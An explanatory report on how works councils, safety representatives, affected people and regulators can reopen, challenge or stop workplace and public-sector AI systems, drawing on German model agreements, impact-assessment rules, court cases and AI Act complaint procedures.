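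## Reopening a workplace system after launch

A works council usually gives its opinion or consent once, before launch, but the provider may change the software every few weeks after that. When France Télévisions started using a language model to run its staff chatbot, a court did not require a new consultation. An employer can also change a tool's effects without installing anything. Managers may start using its activity logs in appraisals, or a trial with ten users may grow to a thousand.

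Negotiating every update from scratch would not work either. If the provider released a new version each month and the council took four weeks over each one, the employer would always be a version behind, even when the new version fixed a security flaw. The two sides therefore need a rule for which changes reopen the agreement, and another for what happens while they disagree.

German employers and works councils can write such rules into a works agreement. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026), a model agreement with commentary from Ruhr University Bochum, cites a survey in which the share of companies with specific rules on AI rose from 2% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. The survey also found that 37% had a general IT agreement that applied to AI.

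### Which changes need new consent

In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide that the union IG Metall published in September 2025, Grasy suggests a rule under which the council's consent counts as given if a change does not affect the type or extent of the processing of employees' personal data. The employer must tell the council about other changes in advance, and the council has four weeks to say whether it needs more information. The council has no deadline for consenting, and the employer may not put a new system into live use until both sides have signed a form describing it. The council can also ask which version is running, so that it can check afterwards whether an update was really minor.

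bayme vbm's *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025), a model agreement from the Bavarian metal and electrical employers' associations, starts from the opposite assumption, that the existing agreement normally covers updates. The employer does not have to report updates that only affect security and stability, but must always report new content modules. The two sides need a new agreement only if an update "fundamentally" changes something on which the works council has a say. If they disagree about whether it does, the employer may roll out the update provisionally.

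Ranft and Wannöffel rely more on fixed bans and a standing AI commission. The commission has two members each from the council and management, plus the company's data protection officer, and any member can call a meeting. It advises both sides, and the council keeps its legal rights. The employer must also require its AI suppliers to document every modification and update. Without this documentation, the employer could miss changes and fail to report them.

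| | Grasy | Ranft and Wannöffel | bayme vbm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a new decision | A change in how the system processes employees' data | The commission's and council's assessment of the risk | A fundamental change to something on which the council has a say |
| Who can start a re-examination | Either side, after an incident or suspected misuse | Any commission member, or an employee who complains | Either side, through a conciliation body |
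| Time limits | Four weeks for the council's first reply | Three months for a pilot, extendable once by up to three | One month to convene the conciliation body and one to reach a solution |
| In the meantime | No live use of a new system before consent | Performance monitoring stays banned | The provisional rollout continues |
| Notice to end the agreement | Three months, to the end of a month | Three months | Left blank |

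Grasy's test is the easiest to apply, but it misses updates that make work harder without processing more data. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. A council could add changes in workload, targets and job content to the list. It should also close a small gap in Grasy's wording, which forbids live use of a "new system" before consent but does not expressly mention a changed one.

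The word "fundamentally" is the weak point of the employers' test, because the employer decides first whether it applies and can go ahead in the meantime. A council that signs this clause may also find it harder to get an injunction later. The council could argue that the clause goes too far, since German courts do not let a council give up the substance of its co-determination rights, but it would be challenging a clause it had agreed to.

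A council cannot insist on the clause it prefers. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide by Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues from the digital industry association Bitkom, explains that neither side can force the other to sign a general agreement on AI. It adds that employers usually want a simple process that lets them introduce IT systems faster. Because the council can still withhold consent from each tool capable of monitoring employees, it can offer quick approval of harmless updates in return for a firm stop on the others.

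### An update that adds performance scores

Suppose a call center uses an AI tool to transcribe and summarize calls, with the council's agreement. The provider then releases an update that uses the same recordings to score every agent's friendliness from 1 to 100 and shows the scores to team leaders.

Under Grasy's clause, the employer cannot treat the update as already approved, because the tool now processes the same recordings in a new way, to evaluate the agents. The employer must describe the scoring to the council and, if the parties have closed the gap in the wording, keep the scoring switched off until the council agrees. The council might refuse, or accept team averages but not individual scores.

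Under the employers' model, the scoring is probably a new module, so the employer must report it. It probably also needs a new agreement, because it measures performance. But team leaders can see the scores while the two sides negotiate. If the council calls for conciliation, the conciliation body has a month to convene and another month to find a solution. The model allows a binding procedure only after that. If conciliation takes 40 working days, the tool would produce 80,000 scores for 40 agents who each take 50 calls a day.

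The Bochum model bans automated performance measurement, so the employer would breach the agreement by using the scores. If a team leader had given an agent a warning because of a low score, the employer would have to withdraw the warning. An agent could also complain, and the company would investigate with the commission's help. If it found a breach of the agreement, data protection law or the AI Act, it would have to begin correcting the problem immediately. As with the Platform Work Directive, one worker's complaint can change the system for everyone. However, an agent with an unbearable workload could not rely on this duty if there had been no such breach.

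All three clauses assume that the employer can control the update. If the provider turns on scoring for all its customers at once, the employer may be unable to keep its promise to the council. When buying the tool, the employer should therefore make sure that it can disable new functions or stay on the previous version for a while.

### Checks between updates

A change clause does not help when the software stays the same but people start using it differently. Grasy gives this as a reason for regular evaluations, at intervals that depend on the system's risk. Either side could demand an extra check after an incident or if it suspected misuse. A qualified person would do the check and present the results to the council, and the two sides would then agree on what to do, if anything.

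The council could also inspect a system at any time. At short notice, the employer would have to provide someone who can demonstrate the settings. In the call center, a council member could ask to see a team leader's screen and find out in a few minutes whether the scores were visible.

The last step is weak because the employer can accept the results of a check and still refuse to change anything. A stronger clause would set the consequences in advance. For example, it might require the employer to switch off a function if a check showed that managers had used it for a banned purpose, and to keep it off until the council agreed to restore it.

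### Ending the agreement

Terminating the agreement doesn't stop the system. Under Grasy's clause, a council that gave notice on 10 March would end the agreement on 30 June. Its rules would still apply until the two sides had negotiated new ones, so the employer could go on using the tool under them.

This continued effect also protects employees, because without it the employer could end a ban on performance scores by cancelling the agreement. Under German law, it applies automatically only where the council has an enforceable right of co-determination. General agreements on AI are usually voluntary, at least in part, so Grasy recommends writing the continued effect into the text. The protection is still weaker once the notice period is over, because the employer can then agree on different terms with individual employees, as Ranft and Wannöffel note.

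In bayme vbm's model, ending the general agreement leaves the agreements on individual systems in force, so a council that wants to renegotiate the rules for one tool must terminate the agreement on that tool. Termination mainly serves to force slow negotiations to start. A council that needs to stop something this week has to use another clause or go to court.

### Deutsche Telekom's standing arrangements

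The German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom used to negotiate a separate agreement for each new technology, but this took too long as AI developed. In October 2022, its management and group works council signed an "AI manifesto", which treats AI as something that can keep changing in use and therefore needs continuing discussion.

According to Ranft and Wannöffel, the process works like this:

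1. Management tells the council about its plans for digital technology, so that the council can get involved before a particular launch.
2. The two sides prepare a profile of each planned system, and a joint body with equal numbers from each side rates its risk to employees.
3. A system at the lowest level usually needs no further negotiation, and the existing IT agreement applies to it.
4. From the second level up, the two sides typically have to renegotiate parts of that agreement.

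A joint "Digi-Board" meets every four weeks. It can approve or reject the introduction of an AI system, and it can revisit the rating of one already in use if the rules may need tightening. The board grew out of an arrangement at the company's service subsidiary, which extended that arrangement to AI in 2020. The council falls back on its legal rights when the discussions reveal a risk to employees.

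A council at Telekom doesn't have to prove that an update is "fundamental" to get it discussed, because the next meeting is never more than about a month away. But a month is a long time if an update is already harming people. The board's power to reject also applies to introducing a system, and a new system is easier to refuse than one that thousands of employees already depend on.

The account comes largely from interviews with Telekom's works councils and a workshop in which a council member took part, so it may be more favorable to the arrangement than one from managers or ordinary employees. The arrangement would also be hard to copy. Telekom was once part of the state postal service and has a long tradition of negotiating change with its workforce, while many small firms have no council members released from their normal jobs to study software. The Bochum commission applies the same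 idea with fewer resources, and its designers developed the model agreement with three smaller companies.

### Faster powers in safety law

Workers can use safety law to stop work within minutes. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work, an employer may not penalize workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. If an update makes a warehouse's robot carts brake too late, a worker can walk away without asking the council or a judge. But the carts keep moving unless her colleagues leave too. The right also does little against harm that builds up slowly, such as exhaustion from rising targets.

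In Australia, workers can elect a health and safety representative to act for a whole group. Under the law that most Australian states share, a representative who has completed the required training has two useful powers:

- **An improvement notice.** If the representative reasonably believes that the employer is breaching safety law, and talking to the employer hasn't solved the problem, she can order it to fix the breach. She must allow at least eight days. The employer can ask for an inspector to review the notice, which suspends it until the inspector decides.
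- **A direction to stop work.** If workers face a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard, the representative can tell them to stop. She must consult the employer first unless the danger is too urgent.

If new software raised packing targets so far that warehouse workers started running between forklifts, the representative could tell them to stop that work at once. She could not order the employer to delete the software, but the employer would have little use for it until packing resumed.

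The call center's friendliness scores would probably not justify a stop, but they might justify a notice, because Australian safety law also covers psychological health. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a Eurofound study that found an association between algorithmic performance monitoring and job strain, exhaustion and work-family conflict. The association doesn't prove that monitoring caused the strain, and a representative would still need evidence from her own workplace.

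New South Wales went further in February 2026, when its parliament passed a law on digital work systems. It requires employers to consider whether allocating work through software creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or excessive surveillance. Union officials with a safety entry permit could also require help to inspect a system when they suspect a breach. This would partly solve the problem of evidence, since a representative can rarely tell from the warehouse floor how the software sets its targets. The law was to start in stages, and the inspection power was not to begin until the state's safety regulator had issued guidelines, so a union should check that it is in force before relying on it.

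### The EU's planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. It could extend protections like those in the Platform Work Directive to ordinary employees. This would affect many people. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses.

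As of 30 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted the act. Its executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped it would do so in early December. The text would then still be only a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states would have to negotiate.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to include a duty to suspend harmful systems. This is a proposal, not an existing right. They also want employers to assess risks throughout a system's use and to remain responsible for software they buy. A suspension duty would add little to the clauses above if only the employer could decide that a system was harmful. If a works council or safety representative could trigger it, German councils could stop a system faster than their own agreements usually allow, and workers without a strong council would gain even more.

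### Whether these powers slow useful technology

Employers object that such powers would delay tools that make work easier or firms more competitive. A council with the power to delay updates will sometimes delay good ones.

Involving workers does not necessarily reduce productivity. Aloisi and De Stefano report that in an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms is a very small sample, and firms in a country without works councils might get different results. The experiment also tested only consultation, so it provides little evidence of what a firm would lose by letting a representative stop a system that is already running.

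The survey that Ranft and Wannöffel cite offers similar evidence. In about half the workplaces, managers and councils generally cooperated over AI, and employees there accepted the technology more readily. But these tended to be larger workplaces in fields such as IT and finance, so cooperation may not explain the greater acceptance. Employees may also find it easier to cooperate over a tool they already like.

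How disruptive a stop is depends partly on how much has to be switched off. In the call center, the employer could switch off the friendliness scores and keep the transcripts and summaries. Agents would lose nothing they relied on, and the employer would temporarily go without a feature it didn't have before the update. A stop would be much more disruptive if the provider had built the scoring into the system that routes the calls, so a council should ask before launch which functions the employer can switch off separately.

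## Making an impact assessment open to challenge

Customers, benefit claimants and job applicants rarely have a works council to negotiate for them, but they may be able to challenge an impact assessment, which many public bodies and some companies must write before they start using an AI system. The assessment typically describes what the system is for, which data it uses, whom it may harm and how, and what the organization will do about those harms. If part of it turns out to be wrong, that is an obvious reason to review the system, but the law seldom lets affected people force a review.

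The deployer nearly always writes the assessment itself. This makes sense because the provider of a tool that ranks benefit claims, for example, doesn't know what a city's staff will do with the ranking. But by the time the deployer writes the assessment, it usually wants the tool, and an official who reports a serious risk makes work for her own department.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must assess any automated system that makes or supports a decision about a client. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the national police among those that have done so.

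The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions include how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The mitigation questions include whom the department consulted and how people can appeal. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting percentage determines which of four levels the system falls into.

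The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level. The table lists the main ones from the 2023 text, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide | None |
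| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

From level II upwards, the department must also tell people that it uses an automated system, and explain each refusal to the person concerned.

The deduction can matter a great deal. Suppose a system scores 90 risk points:

90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is level III

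(90 − 15%) ÷ 169 = 45%, which is level II

A department that earns enough mitigation points no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Both the risk score and the mitigation score come from the department's own answers. If it doesn't know an answer, it is instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option, so a risk that nobody has investigated counts as small.

The department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before launch, and publishes the second version on a government website. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

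An outsider can therefore find a mistake in the assessment, but she cannot make the department redo it. The directive's section on recourse covers only challenges to the decision about her, and the Treasury Board deals with departments that break the rules. She can still use the assessment as evidence in an appeal. If it described a decision's effects as brief and reversible, but she lost her home, the discrepancy would help her case.

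### Two assessments in EU law

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organization to carry out an assessment when its use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organization must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and describe the risks and how it will address them. "Where appropriate", it must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Where necessary, and at least when the risk changes, it must check that its processing still follows the assessment.

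That last duty helps a challenger, who may be able to prove that the risk has changed. A tenant might show, for example, that a housing association has begun using its scoring tool for evictions as well as applications. She cannot order a review herself, but she can complain to the data protection authority, which can order the association to comply or stop the processing. Her main difficulty is finding out what assumptions the assessment was based on, because the GDPR doesn't require anyone to publish it. *AI Omnibus*, by the European non-profit law centre ECNL, adds that in practice these assessments do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively.

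Article 27 of the AI Act requires a separate assessment of fundamental rights, but not before December 2027. The duty covers public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover a supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applicants. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, covered organizations must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to those groups, and say what they will do if the harm occurs.

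Article 27 is weaker than the GDPR on updates. The deployer must update its assessment if it "considers" that something has changed, so a deployer that has noticed no change can argue that it has no duty to act. The Act's recitals suggest that deployers could involve affected groups but don't require it. The deployer must send its results to the supervisory authority, and public authorities must put a summary in the EU database. An outsider who thinks an assessment is missing or wrong can use the weak right to complain in Article 85. As with Article 86, any fine for ignoring Article 27 depends on national law.

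Since July 2026, deployers have also been able to refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this could narrow the impact assessment to data protection risks. ECNL itself recommended cross-references, and points out that deployers must still assess the effects on fundamental rights. But the risk is real, because a lender can handle everyone's data properly and still refuse far too many people from one ethnic group, a problem that a reference to the data protection assessment would not address.

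### American rules for high-impact AI

US federal agencies must assess any "high-impact" AI under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum by the White House budget director, Russell Vought (Vought, 2025). AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like jobs and benefits. The agency must compare the system with its existing procedure, describe the likely effects on civil rights and plan to reassess the system after any significant modification. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

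The agency must stop a high-impact use that doesn't meet these and the other minimum requirements, unless it has a waiver. Outsiders cannot invoke this rule. According to a footnote, the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". People can send feedback where the agency offers that option, but the agency decides what to do with it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy relabeled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Homeland Security had published no update. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits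 of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department was still failing to meet even minimal transparency standards.

Relabeling may become common in hiring. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. The office reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can still strongly influence who gets the job. This seems right where there are many applicants, because an official who studies only the top 20 candidates on a list has not independently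 reviewed the other 500.

Agencies must publish a summary when they decide that a use on the memorandum's list, such as pre-employment screening, is not high-impact. An outsider can therefore criticize the decision, but cannot force the agency to write an assessment it has decided it doesn't need.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, persuaded a court to examine an assessment. South Wales Police were trying out AFR Locate, software that compared the faces of people in public places with a watchlist and automatically deleted the data if a face didn't match. The police had written a data protection assessment, as British law required. Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal* reports that Bridges lost at first, when the lower court decided that the police's paperwork "just about passed muster".

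Bridges won his appeal in August 2020. The Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. GDPR.Report's *Facial recognition technology used unlawfully by South Wales Police, court rules* (2020) quotes the court's objection that the police could use the software at "all event types", without reasonable grounds to think that anyone on the list would be there.

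The assessment wrongly assumed that the deployments respected the right to privacy, so the court found that the police had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or planned measures to address those risks. The police had also not done enough to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

Bridges could sue because the cameras had probably scanned his face, and he didn't have to prove that they had misidentified him. The defective assessment was only one of three failures the court found, and that finding followed largely from its ruling on privacy. Someone who could point only to a poor assessment would have a harder case. The court did not find the use of the cameras disproportionate, so the police could try again with tighter rules. They were using live facial recognition again by 2023.

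### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government stopped its Smart Check system without a lawsuit. It began designing the system in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. An investigation can delay payments and lead to an unannounced home visit, and more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It hoped to investigate fewer people and save €2.4 million a year.

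The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, did not. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, records three objections:

- Treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
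- The city would be processing everyone's personal data to catch very few people. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- There was too little transparency and democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. It was free to do so because the council could only advise.

Two months later, the city tested the model for bias. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it was nearly twice as likely to flag those with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. After data scientists changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

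The city then tried Smart Check on real applications for several months in 2023. It had claimed in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. The city could not confirm this in its final evaluation. The model appeared to wrongly flag fewer applications than the old method, but the evaluators could not tell whether it discriminated. The Pulitzer Center's account is harsher and describes the system as neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

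In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The Participation Council got what it wanted 20 months after asking for it, but it could not force the decision. The outcome depended on the city making fairness a condition, measuring it, and treating an inconclusive result as a failure, and a city more interested in the savings could have read the same evaluation as a success.

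### The model in environmental law

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed impact assessments for public agencies' algorithms, based partly on those used in environmental law. Its proposal included a way for affected people to challenge an inadequate assessment. Canada and the US federal government adopted assessments without a way to challenge them.

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. People whom the project would harm can sue if the study is missing or inadequate, and a court can cancel the approval. The court doesn't decide whether the project is a good idea. An agency that has described the damage honestly may still go ahead, as a French employer may after consulting its works council.

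European residents and environmental groups have similar rights. In *Wells* (2004), the authorities had allowed an old quarry near a woman's home in England to reopen without an assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that they had to remedy this, for example by suspending or revoking the permission. In *Altrip* (2013), it held that people must also be able to challenge a defective assessment. National courts may not make them prove that a proper assessment would have changed the outcome. The same rule would help anyone challenging an AI system, since an outsider can seldom prove what a deployer would have done with better information.

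Environmental law is less helpful once a project has begun. American agencies must update an environmental study if significant new information appears before they have finished acting. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an agency did not have to update its study of a land-use plan after approving the plan, even though off-road vehicle use had increased. A deployer could similarly argue that its decision ended when it launched the system. An AI rule should therefore treat continued use of the system as an ongoing decision by the deployer.

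The threat of lawsuits can also make assessments longer and slower. American environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and many ran to hundreds of pages. Agencies write at length partly because projects like dams and highways are complicated, and partly because they expect someone to sue over anything they leave out. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies, partly because of these delays. If anyone could sue over any omission from an AI assessment, deployers would probably write longer assessments and take longer to finish them too.

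### Turning the document into a trigger

A narrower right would let outsiders reopen an assessment when they can show that one of its main assumptions is false. This would require the deployer to publish the assessment, state its assumptions in a form that people can check, and reopen the assessment when someone presents good evidence against one of them.

A promise to "take measures to ensure fairness" is almost impossible to disprove. A city could instead state that, among applicants who have done nothing wrong, its system will flag foreign nationals at most 1.2 times as often as citizens, and publish the figures every quarter so that a welfare association could check them. If the city relies on human review, it could state that caseworkers spend at least ten minutes on each flagged application, and a caseworker would know whether that was true. Incident reports could provide further evidence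 on both claims.

The assessment should also specify what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the system wrongly flags 20 of 400 honest foreign applicants and 14 of 400 honest citizens. The rate for foreign applicants is 1.4 times the rate for citizens, but even if the system treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large almost 30% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. Amsterdam's alderman required the city to show that Smart Check did not discriminate. That requirement is reasonable for a system that can delay a poor person's only income, though it would be excessive for one that sorts emails.

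The duty to reopen needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. For example, the deployer might have 30 days to correct the affected part of the assessment or publish its reasons for rejecting the evidence. If it did neither, it would have to suspend the affected function. A regulator or court would need the power to enforce this, because otherwise the deployer would again be the only judge of its own assessment.

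Deployers would have an incentive to keep their assumptions vague, so they should not be free to choose what to state. The EU's AI Office has to produce a template for the assessments under Article 27. It could use the template to ask for error rates for each affected group, the planned number of decisions and the time staff will spend on each.

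## Complaining to a regulator or suing over the whole system

Outsiders who cannot make a deployer correct its impact assessment can complain to a regulator or sue. Either a regulator or a court may be able to stop the system for everyone. Complaining to a regulator is usually free, but the regulator largely decides whether to investigate. A court has to rule on any claim it accepts, but a lawsuit can take years and cost more than most people can afford alone.

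### Filing a complaint under the AI Act

Suppose a call center uses software to analyze its workers' voices and show team leaders who sounds bored or irritable. The AI Act's ban on using AI to infer employees' emotions probably covers this, so one of the workers decides to complain under Article 85.

Her complaint normally goes to the national market surveillance authority, the body that supervises AI systems in her country. She may have trouble finding it. Member states had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025, but in April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries, and 3 of those were provisional.

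The Commission's AI Office handles some complaints instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendments gave the office sole responsibility for systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google Search among these services. The call center bought its software from an independent company, so the agent should write to her national authority.

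The AI Office has an online complaint form for the systems it supervises. According to the European Commission, complainants must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the suspected breach. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They then receive a reference number, and the office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority. PPC Land points out that the form's page lists fewer exceptions to the office's responsibility than the amended Act does. Someone who relies on the page could therefore write to the wrong authority, so it makes sense to consent to a referral from the start.

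The Commission's description of the form mentions no deadline for dealing with a complaint and no decision at the end. The form also doesn't cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A ChatGPT user could complain that the chatbot breaks the rules on AI systems, but not that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of the underlying model. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about such a failure through a separate channel, but it may hesitate because the model's supplier can get access to the file to defend itself.

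### From a complaint to a recall

Article 85 only requires the authority to take the agent's complaint "into account" in its supervision, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* shows. What happens next depends on Article 79, which sets out this procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*:

1. If the authority has "sufficient reason" to think that the software endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the software complies with the Act.
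2. If the software doesn't comply, the authority must order the company responsible to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days.
3. If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the authority must itself restrict or ban the software in its country, and notify the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take suitable measures too. For a banned practice, such as reading employees' emotions, the period is only 30 days.

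A withdrawal stops the provider from supplying the system to new customers. A recall also aims to get it back from existing customers or disable it. If the authority ordered only a withdrawal, the agent's team leader could still see who sounded bored. But deployers also count as "operators" under the Act, so the authority could order the call center to stop using the system.

The authority can inspect the provider's documentation, data sets and source code, whereas Civio had to litigate for seven years to get access to BOSCO's code. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, according to PPC Land. Such a penalty would worry a large company far more than the €90,000 that CS Group risked in France.

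The agent cannot make the authority use these powers. The authority decides whether it has sufficient reason to begin an evaluation, and Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation. If it took eight months, the software could keep rating her voice for that time and another 15 working days. Article 85 gives her no way to ask for the software to be switched off in the meantime.

The procedure is also of little use yet against most stand-alone high-risk systems. *Article 79*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the kinds of breach that can justify a national ban, including failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements don't apply until December 2027, so an authority can hardly find that a hiring tool breaches them now. Once they apply, the European Commission's *Article 82* will also let an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act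 but is still dangerous. A complainant would still have to allege a breach to use Article 85, but the authority could find a different problem when it investigates.

### Reports from insiders

An engineer at the company that makes the emotion software may know much more than the agent but be afraid to give her name. At the end of November 2025 the Commission opened a separate channel for such people. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers are among those who may use it, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report anonymously and attach documents, and the AI Office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox.

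The channel covers providers of general-purpose models and of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An employee of such a provider could therefore report that her company had skipped a risk assessment for its model, which a member of the public cannot report through the complaint form. The engineer in this example would probably have to use a national channel, because the AI Office does not supervise her company's software.

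Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Act's protection against retaliation would apply only from August 2026, after the tool had opened. Insiders can now report anonymously and have that protection, but they still cannot force the AI Office to act on their reports.

### A data protection complaint

Because a recording of the agent's voice is personal data, she can also complain to her country's data protection authority. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, that authority must tell her about the progress and outcome of her complaint. If it doesn't handle the complaint, or tells her nothing for three months, she can take the authority to court under Article 78.

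She can also go to court if the authority rejects her complaint. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, including its substance. It did so in two cases involving SCHUFA, decided on the same day as its separate *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores.

This right has limits. An authority can meet the three-month deadline by writing that it is still investigating. The Court of Justice also held in 2024 that when an authority finds a breach, it doesn't have to impose a fine or another measure if none is necessary, for instance because the company has already dealt with the problem. So the agent can insist on a proper answer, but she can't choose the remedy.

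The difference between the two laws matters most when an authority does nothing. If neither authority has replied after three months, the agent has a clear case against the data protection authority. To sue the AI authority, she would have to find a remedy in her country's administrative law, and might have to pay a lawyer to argue that she was entitled to a decision at all. An overworked official also has a reason to deal first with complaints that could end in court.

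The GDPR lets fewer people complain than the EU AI Act does. Article 77 of the GDPR is for people who think someone has misused their own data, so a researcher who finds a fault by testing a system may have to rely on Article 85 of the AI Act.

Data protection authorities can also stop a system quickly. At the end of March 2023, ten days after a data leak at OpenAI, Italy's authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it made changes. The authority acted on its own initiative, so the case doesn't show that a complainant could force such an order. Orders are also hard to enforce against companies with no offices or assets in the EU. Pi and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has not complied with GDPR fines.

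### Petitions about self-driving cars

Unlike Article 85, US vehicle safety law sets a deadline for the regulator's answer. Any interested person may petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate a possible defect, and the agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days. It must promptly begin a proceeding if it grants the petition, or publish its reasons if it denies it. The agency may decline to investigate even a plausible defect. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) explains that the agency also considers its priorities and its chances of winning a lawsuit over the result.

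People can use this procedure against AI systems that drive cars. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA (2026), about 1,000 vehicles are involved, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to videos. The agency's file lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA opened the petition on 9 October, and the 120 days end on 21 January 2027.

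The agency may well miss that date. It took 13 months to deny the Tesla recall petition in the 2021 notice. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the agency took three years to reject another, which alleged that the cars' controls made drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. A June 2023 petition blamed an electronic fault for sudden acceleration in about 2.2 million Teslas. *US Rejects Petition to Recall 2.2 Million Teslas Over Sudden-Acceleration Claims* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency closed it on 4 December 2026, three and a half years later.

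These petitions are only a few examples involving one manufacturer, and the agency may have been right to deny them. It found no evidence of a defect in the pedal case and thought driver error was the likely cause in the one that ended in December. But they show that a deadline does little if nothing happens when the agency misses it. The law doesn't treat a late petition as granted, and the cars stay on the road. A federal appeals court held in 1988, in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole*, that courts could not review the agency's refusal to investigate. Petitioners therefore eventually get published reasons, but have no equivalent of Article 78 for challenging them.

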